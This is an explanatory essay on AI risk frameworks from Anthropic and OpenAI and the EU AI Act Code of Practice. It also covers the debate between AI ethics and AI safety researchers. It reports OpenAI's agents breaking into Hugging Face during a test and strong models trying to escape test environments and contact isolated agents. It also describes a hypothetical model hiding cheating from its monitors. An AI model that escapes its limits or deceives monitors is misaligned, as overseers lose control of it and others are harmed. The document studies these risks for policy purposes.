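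In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay proactive. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the releases will wait until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. Enforcing rules on users therefore limited a release, which is unexpected given the division between the two systems. Separately, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its scaling policy.

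OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 announcement, requires safeguards that ["sufficiently minimize"] the risk.

OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High level, and also during development at Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an internet forum in 2025, pointed out that the framework did not specify the response to Critical capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical for cyberattacks. By 1 September, less than a year and a half after the critique, it had decided that Astra was. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

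In July, between the framework's publication and this decision, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Neither system was well suited to prevent that. A usage policy restricts customers, and no customer was involved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes what had changed by then:

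- A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.
- Frontier models train without live internet access.
- OpenAI monitors every internal use in which a model has tools.
- Its strongest models try to escape their test environments and to contact agents from which they should be isolated.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These changes move the first decision from release to training, where the attack happened. It remains somewhat unclear who makes the final decision, since OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions and that a board committee may oversee them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also disputes that it dissolved its team for catastrophic risks and says the team remains.

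### Sorting one model's test results

Developers publish a system card with a new model, a document that reports how it performed in tests. Here is how six findings from an invented system card would fall under the two companies' rules:

| Finding | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model reliably helps a science student make a known nerve agent | First weapons threshold | Biological and chemical threshold |
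| It breaks into well-protected systems on its own | No threshold for misuse by customers | Critical cyber threshold |
| It hides evidence of cheating from its monitors | Evidence for the misaligned AI threshold | Evidence for the safety review at each stage |
| It builds a fake news site on request | Usage policy | Rules on behaviour and use |
| It ranks equally good job applicants lower if their names sound foreign | Usage policy: the customer must supply human oversight | Rules on behaviour and use |
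| It agrees with a distressed user's delusions | Rules on behaviour | Rules on behaviour |

The first three findings could delay a release. For the last three, the usual remedies are more training, a filter or a warning to customers, and neither company has published a threshold that would require it to delay release. The job applicants are in the weakest position. Anthropic's policy requires the employer to oversee the ranking, but an employer who looks at one applicant at a time may never notice the pattern that the developer found in a test.

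The hiring result is also the easiest of the six to measure. A tester can submit 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the name and count how often the model chooses each name. The evidence about hidden cheating is less conclusive, because a model that hides its cheating well would leave few signs of it.

### Manipulation, the risk that changes sides

Companies have disagreed most visibly about persuasion. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from late 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from its tracked categories, and OpenAI moved it to the rules on how its models behave and how customers use them. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

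Anthropic handles manipulation through its usage policy. In November 2026 it combined its rules on deceptive campaigns in one section and lifted its blanket ban on personalised campaign targeting, so a campaign may now use Claude to prepare voter information in several languages. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* quotes the company as saying the section covers deception "of any kind (whether political or commercial)". Chin notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, lists weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour as its areas of consensus, but not harmful manipulation, which the EU adds.

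A hypothetical election shows why the risk is hard to classify. Candidate A leads by 50,000 votes. Candidate B's campaign uses a model to write to two million of A's supporters and persuades one in fifty to switch. Those 40,000 switches move the margin by 80,000, because each takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so B wins. If every message is true and openly from the campaign, no rule against deception applies, and a reviewer who read a thousand of them would find no reason to refuse any.

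A capability threshold could account for the total effect, but someone would have to set it in advance. Persuading one voter in fifty would decide this election but make no difference in a landslide. The right threshold also depends on how many people the campaign can reach, which no test of the model can establish. A company that takes the risk seriously has reason to use both usage rules and a threshold, because the rules catch lies that a threshold would ignore, and a threshold could catch honest messages that are unprecedentedly effective. Companies already list weapons under both.

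### Risks with no threshold

OpenAI's five criteria help explain why some grave harms have no threshold. The table applies them to four cases from earlier examples. The ratings are one reasonable reading, not OpenAI's own.

| Case | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Novel | Immediate or irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pathogen attack | Yes | Partly, through capability tests | Yes | Yes, if AI gives novices new abilities | Yes |
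| Medical chatbot whose errors kill 10,000 people a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Credit model that overcharges poor districts by $1 billion a year | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Government that can no longer run its benefits system without AI | Yes | Poorly | Hard to say | Yes | Possibly irreversible |

The chatbot kills enough people to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It fails only the novelty criterion, because doctors also miss signs of illness. That criterion keeps a framework focused on dangers that AI creates, but it would matter little to the victims. The credit model would take two centuries to do $200 billion of damage. The benefits system fails the criteria mainly because nobody knows how to measure the loss.

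Several other risks have no clear place in either system. Thresholds describe what one model can do, whereas the attack on Hugging Face depended on hundreds of agents working together. Job losses and the energy use of data centres result from many lawful uses, so there is no single request to refuse or capability to test. Some dangers have no category because nobody has foreseen them.

Anthropic has also removed a threshold that could have covered loss of control. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic made this ability a checkpoint that prompted further tests, because it judged that the abilities it had first considered would not justify the stronger safeguards.

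### How the frameworks scored

Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all of them. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion they gave a score, a supporting quotation and a suggestion. The criteria fall into four groups:

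- Risk identification: does the company classify known risks, search for unknown ones, and model how each leads to harm?
- Risk analysis and evaluation: does it state how much risk it will accept, and turn that into measurable thresholds?
- Risk treatment: does it specify safeguards in advance and check that they keep working?
- Risk governance: does it establish who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who audits it?

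An invented example of a complete rule in the second group is "if the model answers 60 per cent of these pathogen questions correctly, then our filters must stop 99 per cent of attempts to misuse it". The company would also have to explain why 99 per cent is enough. Few companies supplied anything this specific.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

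| Group | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the largest gap, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still new. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and none reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. For loss of control, companies typically described research directions instead of safeguards. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

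These scores measure what companies had written down, not how they behaved, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. The criteria build on a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is a co-author of the study, so a company that rejected the proposal would dispute much of its low score. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's changes after the break-in. Still, the median is low enough that modest changes to the weighting would not make it a good result.

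### Keeping the two systems apart

Separate classifications suit different kinds of evidence. A company can test what a model knows about pathogens before anyone uses it, but it learns about new forms of fraud largely from its users. The work also needs different experts, since a microbiologist can judge a laboratory protocol but is the wrong person to judge a harassment complaint. A short list of the gravest risks keeps them from always being neglected in favour of problems that make the news each week. Anthropic gives a similar reason for limiting its policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

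Defenders of separation can also argue that only a short list of harms allows clear stopping rules. If any harm could halt a release, either nothing would be released or staff would learn to overlook the rule. The frameworks support this argument less than they should. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It revised the threshold again in July.

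Stopping rules would be easier to write for some everyday harms. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot each week and 100,000 of them mention suicidal thoughts. If the old model answers dangerously in 1 per cent of these conversations and the new one in 2 per cent, the new model would give 1,000 more people a dangerous answer every week. Testers could detect the difference in 10,000 simulated conversations, where they would expect about 200 dangerous answers instead of 100. A rule against releasing a model that does worse than its predecessor on this test would be clearer than most thresholds in the frameworks.

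Companies can act without such a rule. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. But the update had already reached the public, and a company under commercial pressure can decide differently next time.

The division also affects what the law can enforce. Under California's SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine applies to the framework, so it does not cover a risk that the developer has moved into its usage policy. OpenAI (2026) announces a further framework for the company's legal duties in California and the EU, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. If the company drops a risk from its own list, the document it writes for regulators may therefore also give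 that risk less attention, unless the law names it.

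## Mandatory and optional risks in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines this term, but the list of risks is in the voluntary Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). In November 2024, the experts' list of risks that every developer must assess included discrimination, but they had removed it by March 2025.

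### The Act's definition

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) and takes its three essential characteristics of such a risk from it. Under this definition, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Its impact on the EU market can be significant either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

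High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Damage to fundamental rights, such as privacy or freedom from discrimination, can therefore make a risk's impact significant even if nobody is injured. The words "actual or reasonably foreseeable" cover documented and anticipated harms equally. The requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is harder to meet, because employers discriminated long before they had AI, and a simple hiring model can discriminate too.

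### Four versions of the list

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six mandatory risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Companies could also identify others, such as large-scale surveillance. The drafters had not yet settled how to decide whether a risk was systemic, and asked readers for their views.

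The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) included some criteria for selecting risks: whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, whether it could develop quickly or be hard to reverse, whether major international frameworks recognised it, and whether a model developer could assess it. The draft kept discrimination on the list but limited it to large-scale, illegal discrimination caused by a model's own tendencies, which excluded deliberate misuse. It made automated research part of a broader risk called loss of human oversight. Companies also had to consider a second list of risks, which included privacy and major accidents.

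The next draft appeared on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). It moved discrimination to the second list, which the drafters now described as risks "for potential consideration". In *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter to the Commission, groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19 quoted this heading and called the change radical.

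In the table, "mandatory" means that every company following the Code has to assess the risk as systemic. "Must consider" means that a company has to think about the risk when looking for further risks but may conclude that it is not systemic.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
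| Cyberattacks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of oversight | Not separate | Part of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory if illegal | May consider | Must consider |
| Privacy | May consider | Must consider | May consider | Must consider |
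| Images of child sexual abuse | Open question | Must consider | May consider | Must consider |
| Environmental damage | May consider | Must consider | Left out | Must consider |

The final text partly reversed the March change by again requiring companies to consider the second group of risks, but it did not restore discrimination as a mandatory risk.

### The final text

Samwald and colleagues call the four mandatory risks "specified systemic risks":

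- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model makes attacks significantly easier or more damaging, or contributes to an accident.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

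Two of the three catastrophic cases clearly fit the Code's mandatory risks. The pathogen attack belongs under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The deceptive agent belongs under loss of control, because the Code lists deception as a possible cause, and a company has to assess this risk before anyone is harmed. Gradual loss of control fits poorly, because the definition concerns control over a model. The benefits agency could still switch off its software, even though the agency could not work without it. A company might instead consider such a case as a risk to society as a whole.

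For everything outside the four specified risks, the company follows three steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could be systemic, covering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The drafters give examples for it to draw on, including discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power. It also takes past incidents and near misses into account.
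2. It analyses the sources of each risk and its characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.

Suppose a developer's old model screened 100,000 job applications a year and unfairly marked down 5 in every 100. Its new model is more accurate and marks down only 3 in 100, but it screens 10 million, so the number of people treated unfairly rises from 5,000 to 300,000 a year. The Code requires the company to put discrimination on its initial list of risks, and it includes discriminatory bias and the number of users among the sources of risk to examine. But it also makes being specific to high-impact capabilities an essential characteristic of a systemic risk. Since the rate of unfair marking fell as the model improved, the company could argue that the risk lacks this characteristic and assess it no further.

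A provider could not drop a weapons risk this way, even if its model knew almost no chemistry. For each specified risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its current model has not reached. For any other risk it judges systemic, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In both cases, it must decide whether the risk is acceptable before it proceeds.

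If the company decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk, its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, must still describe how it looked for risks of all five types. The AI Office could then ask why 300,000 unfair rankings did not qualify as a systemic risk.

### Whether a risk must be specific to advanced models

The drafters' main argument was that selected risks should result from high-impact capabilities. The fullest legal reply is *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group. CDT objects that this reading adds a second requirement. It argues that once a model is advanced enough to fall under the rules, the developer should assess the risks that come from the model's scale as well as those from its new abilities.

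The Act's wording supports the drafters' reading on one point. Its definition of systemic risk includes the word "specific", which CDT's reading makes nearly redundant. If every serious risk from an advanced model were systemic, the legislators could have omitted the clause.

But the word cannot mean that a risk arises only with advanced AI, because people already make chemical weapons, break into computers and spread propaganda without it. If these risks qualify, they do so because advanced capabilities can make them substantially worse. Discrimination should qualify too if more capable models make it worse. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. This is good evidence against excluding discrimination as a category, though it covers only one form of bias, and others may shrink as models improve.

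The drafters' earlier choice of risks also weakens their argument. In December 2024 they named the capability requirement among the considerations behind that choice, and they still selected discrimination. The Act did not change between December and March. The definition may allow the drafters to exclude discrimination, but in December they did not think it required them to.

Other provisions support the critics to different degrees. CDT points out that Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions harmful bias, discrimination and privacy. A recital helps interpret a law but does not create a duty by itself. *Civil society's urgent warning* relies on the Commission's power to designate a model because of its impact. Although that provision classifies models rather than risks, it creates a problem for the narrow reading. A model designated for its impact alone might have no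 unusual capability to which a risk could be specific, so its developer could have no systemic risk to assess.

The open letter also cites the Act's legislators, who objected to the March draft in their own letter. Their view is useful evidence of what they intended, but a court would start with the Act's text.

CDT's appeal to international practice is less convincing. The Act requires the Code to take account of international approaches, and CDT notes that the 2025 International AI Safety Report classed privacy and environmental harms as systemic risks. But that report used "systemic" more broadly, to include risks that do not depend on advanced capabilities.

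### Model design and other laws

Another reason for the March change was that risks to fundamental rights appear more clearly in finished products than in the underlying models. For example, a general-purpose model can reject job applicants only after an employer connects it to a recruitment system. The open letter replies that developers affect these risks when they train and fine-tune a model. Article 55 of the Act supports this reply because it covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If a model learns a prejudice in training, the developer's duty can therefore begin before any employer buys a product.

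The drafters also argued that other laws, and other parts of the AI Act, would deal with these risks better. CDT goes through the laws one by one:

- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to products. A product may use an advanced model without counting as high-risk, and then those rules do not apply.
- The General Data Protection Regulation protects personal data, but whether it applies to a given model depends on a case-by-case assessment.
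- The Digital Services Act requires an assessment of risks to fundamental rights only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act covers designated "gatekeeper" companies and contains no assessment of this kind.

Hiring software counts as high-risk, so the product rules apply to it. The company selling it must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information. It may be unable to correct bias in a model it did not train. Under the March draft, the model's developer did not have to tell the seller what measures it had taken to detect bias. The drafters' argument is therefore stronger for privacy, where data protection law can bind the developer directly, than for discrimination. The Act's definition does not exclude risks that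 other laws also cover.

Companies must also report serious incidents, which under the Act include infringements of laws protecting fundamental rights. A developer could therefore have to report a discriminatory outcome of a kind it never had to assess beforehand. Under the final Code, the report would at least become evidence the next time the company looked for systemic risks.

Some critics objected to the priorities as well as the legal reasoning. In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) contrasted "evidenced current risks" to rights with "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". The German appliedAI Institute complained that the March draft put existential risks ahead of the Act's purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. "Existential" is too strong a word, because an attack on a power grid or a manipulated election need not threaten humanity's survival.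 CDT's complaint about evidence is better founded, but the Act covers foreseeable effects as well as documented harm.

### The burden on smaller developers

Researchers at Hugging Face wanted a shorter mandatory list for different reasons. In *EU AI Act* (2025), they accepted cyber offence because developers can describe specific attacks, test for them and reduce the danger. They objected to the other three because they saw no established scientific way to show that weapons risks have been properly assessed, no agreed meaning of "harmful" or "manipulation", and no plausible hazard in loss of control, which they called closer to science fiction. They argued that a large company could produce some test results loosely related to these subjects, but a small developer that relied on open, collaborative research could not.

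The post *EU AI Act* proposed moving three of the four mandatory risks to the optional list until the next review, which would have left only cyber offence mandatory. An earlier post with the same title, about the first draft, warned that work on the selected risks would leave better-documented ones short of resources.

The Act's definition does not mention a developer's size, but its computing threshold exempts most small developers in practice. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a statement by the drafters that the duties apply to the most advanced models, such as OpenAI's o3. Hugging Face doubts that this group will stay small, because small teams increasingly reach the same performance with fewer resources. The Commission could designate such a team's model even if it fell below the computing threshold.

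Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, rejects the premise that a company's size should matter. Bryson argues that the scale of the harm matters instead, and that nobody should start a project without the resources to handle its liabilities. This is right about the risks, since a released pathogen would be just as deadly if a small company's model had helped to make it. But the Act does allow small companies simpler forms of compliance.

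Samwald and colleagues let smaller companies give less detail in their reports and seek help from the AI Office. Any developer can also save some work by showing that its model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed an assessment. It must know the other model's design and safeguards, so a small developer could compare its model with a well-documented open one but not with a rival's secret one. These concessions reduce the work but do not address the objection that some of the required tests are scientifically immature.

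Sixteen months after the researchers compared loss of control to science fiction, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack fell short of loss of control, but it is now hard to maintain that a model evading its developer's limits is implausible. Their criticism of the tests is still sound, because estimates of this risk rest mostly on expert judgement.

### Enforcement since August 2026

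The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a Portuguese trade agency's copy of the Commission's announcement, the AI Office has been able to enforce them for new models since August 2026 and will be able to enforce them for older ones from August 2027.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not listed. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently.

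A company that has not signed the Code must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. It cannot rely on the Code's division between specified risks and others, so the general definition, which refers to fundamental rights, matters more directly. Signatories can show compliance more easily, but following the Code is not conclusive evidence of it. The AI Office could still challenge a signatory that dismissed discrimination as a risk without good reason.

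The public frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared in the previous section, set no threshold for discrimination or privacy. *Civil society's urgent warning* found that only one of the industry frameworks cited in support of the March draft set out to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Those frameworks predate the final Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code and written for an imaginary developer, covers the four specified risks and allows for any others the developer identifies.

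A published framework may also differ from the one the regulator receives. Companies that follow the Code must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. A company could therefore use a document that outsiders never see to classify discrimination as a systemic risk, or to explain why it does not. Job applicants whom the model ranked unfairly cannot check that explanation against the company's test results, as the AI Office can.

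## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers

The drafters of the EU's Code had to decide whether discrimination belonged on the same mandatory list as weapons and loss of control. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety had argued about that kind of choice for years. AI ethics grew out of studies of systems in use, such as face analysis software with uneven error rates and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. AI safety owes much to warnings from writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines more capable than people. It is now largely technical research on making AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable. Some researchers work in both fields.

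### Two arguments about categories

Critics from AI ethics object to making catastrophe the starting point for classifying harm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Money, staff and political attention for dealing with AI harms are limited.
2. Talk of human extinction draws them away from harms that people already suffer.
3. Safety researchers define harm by what a model does, such as giving dangerous instructions, and not by who gets hurt.
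4. Therefore, categories designed around catastrophe will neglect the people whom AI already harms.

In *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, Silva (2026) argues that AI companies and government institutes determine what other people regard as safety by choosing which risks to test for. As a result, Silva argues, dangers to "humanity" count as catastrophes while harm to Black people counts as bias. Silva considers anti-Blackness, meaning racism directed specifically at Black people, already catastrophic because it provided a justification for slavery and colonialism.

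Silva also relies on a 2024 article by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace ideas behind the AI safety movement to eugenics. That history may help explain why some harms received less attention, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI model could help a terrorist make a pathogen. An epidemic would kill Black people too, and it would probably kill more people in districts with few hospital beds. Recording who gets hurt would therefore be useful for catastrophes as well as for discrimination.

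Researchers who worry about catastrophe have a different objection, which concerns lists built from past cases:

1. The worst possible outcomes, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control, would be far worse than any harm AI has done, and nobody could correct them afterwards.
2. A list built from past cases has no category for an outcome that has never occurred, and a list sorted by kind of harm does not show which outcomes are worst.
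3. People who rely on a list pay most attention to what is on it.
4. Therefore, lists built from past cases will neglect the worst outcomes.

Some public statements go further and treat the size of the danger as enough to settle priorities. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". The same is true of extinction by asteroid, so how much attention AI deserves also depends on how likely it is to cause extinction and whether that likelihood can be reduced.

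Safety researchers also complain that recommendations from AI ethics are hard to put into practice, because an engineer told to make a model more just or inclusive may not know what to change. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "scoping argument" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The complaint is fair for some recommendations but not for the field as a whole. For example, an engineer can measure a speech recogniser's error rates for two groups of speakers much more precisely than anyone can measure the risk of losing control of an AI system.

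In their arguments about categories, both sides assume that a list draws attention to its contents and away from everything else. If they are right, each side has good reason to worry about a list written only by the other.

### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument more formally. They reconstruct it with two premises, that talk of existential risk has four effects and that anything with these effects distracts from the real harms of today's AI. For each effect they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so not all of them are neutral in this dispute.

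| Claimed effect | Reply from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, and they usually played risks down |
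| Companies steer public discussion towards future risks | Google's chief executive publicly called biased output from its image generator unacceptable, and Google took the feature offline |
| Politicians write laws about future AI systems | In 2024 California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The replies about investment and executives are convincing because the effects have simpler explanations. Later events have weakened the reply about politicians. A year after the veto, the same governor signed SB 53, which is mainly about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The EU's Code also kept the assessment of catastrophic risks mandatory when it made the assessment of discrimination optional, though the drafters gave legal reasons, so fear of catastrophe may not have caused the change.

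Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data may do little to prevent an AI system from escaping control. Their main reply is that the total amount of attention is not always fixed, and they cite evidence that interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew as existential risk became prominent.

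In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how news headlines about AI affect public concern about its risks. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

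This is good evidence against the idea that people can worry about only one kind of AI risk, but it is weaker evidence about institutions. Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors who check hiring and credit software, and public concern about catastrophe persuades the government to have three inspectors examine weapons risks. The government could hire three more without reducing the existing work, or it could reassign three of the ten, leaving the regulator able to carry out 30 per cent fewer checks on hiring and credit software. A survey could find the same level of public concern about discrimination in either case. The experiments also measured responses to a few headlines, whereas the critics are concerned with years of news coverage and lobbying.

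Some sceptics argue that catastrophic risks need no special attention because they depend on familiar human failings, such as careless design, too much trust in machines, malicious use and weak regulation. If so, preventing ordinary harms would also prevent catastrophes, and the existing categories might be enough. Swoboda and colleagues reply that someone would still have to study catastrophic scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They add that if every technological harm counts as a human failing, the argument is true but gives no guidance. Human failings at OpenAI contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, but a review of ordinary software faults probably would not have considered agents that coordinate in secret.

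### One field for all AI harms

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose to end the dispute by redefining the field. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Bias, privacy violations and misinformation would count as safety problems, along with biological weapons and loss of control.

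Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare this definition with two narrower ones. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception limits it to the methods of safety engineering, so it leaves out proposals to license the developers of large models and philosophical work on whether AI agents would have reasons to seek power. They judge each definition by how well it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether it would help reduce harm.

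Much technical research in AI safety concerns present models and has no special connection with catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the example of a language model that writes both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text in its training data, so it would be odd to assign the two problems to different fields. They also argue that anyone who wants to reduce harm should choose projects on their merits, and that a definition of AI safety limited to catastrophe excludes some projects before anyone has compared them.

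An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), supports the claim about existing research. It sorted the risks addressed in 383 AI safety papers into eight types, and the largest group was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or corrupted images. The review warns that equating safety with existential risk may drive away researchers with other motives and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of existential catastrophe. However, its search ended in November 2023 and covered mainly peer-reviewed work, so it missed many of the preprints and forum posts in which researchers discuss catastrophe.

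One worry is that a broader field would neglect catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it had more merit than other research. They suspect that it does not, and safety researchers who disagree will not find this reply reassuring.

The answer also depends on people being able to compare merit. Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two projects. One would certainly prevent 20,000 wrongful refusals of benefits a year. The other would halve a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill 100 million people, saving 5,000 lives a year on average. The pandemic project looks better if the foundation trusts the probability and much worse if it thinks the figure is a guess. Putting both projects in one field does not remove this difficulty. A foundation with a separate fund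 for each would be sure to support both kinds of work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not answer this practical argument for narrower categories.

A definition based on preventing harm also leaves out part of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about legitimate power, and about justice for people AI has already harmed, fall largely outside it. A woman unfairly rejected by a hiring model may want an explanation and compensation even if neither would prevent another rejection. Silva warns against using the study's findings to absorb research on race into AI safety on that field's existing terms. A common field could therefore give ethics researchers access to more venues and money while making some of their questions harder to ask.

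### How much the fields engage with each other

Three studies have measured the division between the fields by analysing large sets of papers. The most recent version of *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines whether researchers in each field discuss the other. Roytburg and Miller examine who writes papers with whom, and Silva examines what the papers are about.

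| | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Roytburg and Miller | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,555, about half from each field | 6,442 on safety or ethics | 69,290, including 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics |
| Where they came from | Two ethics conferences, an earlier collection of safety papers, and 35 safety laboratories and researchers | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
| Main result | 95.4% did not engage with the other field | 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field | No safety paper named Black communities |

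Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the concerns of both. Scores of 3 or 4 counted as high, which gave four groups:

- Disengagement, with little of either: 95.4 per cent of papers.
- Coexistence, in which the concerns of both fields appear together but nobody discusses the tension between them: 72 papers.
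- Bridging, with high scores on both scales: 59 papers.
- Confrontation, in which researchers discuss the other field mainly to reject its approach: 32 papers.

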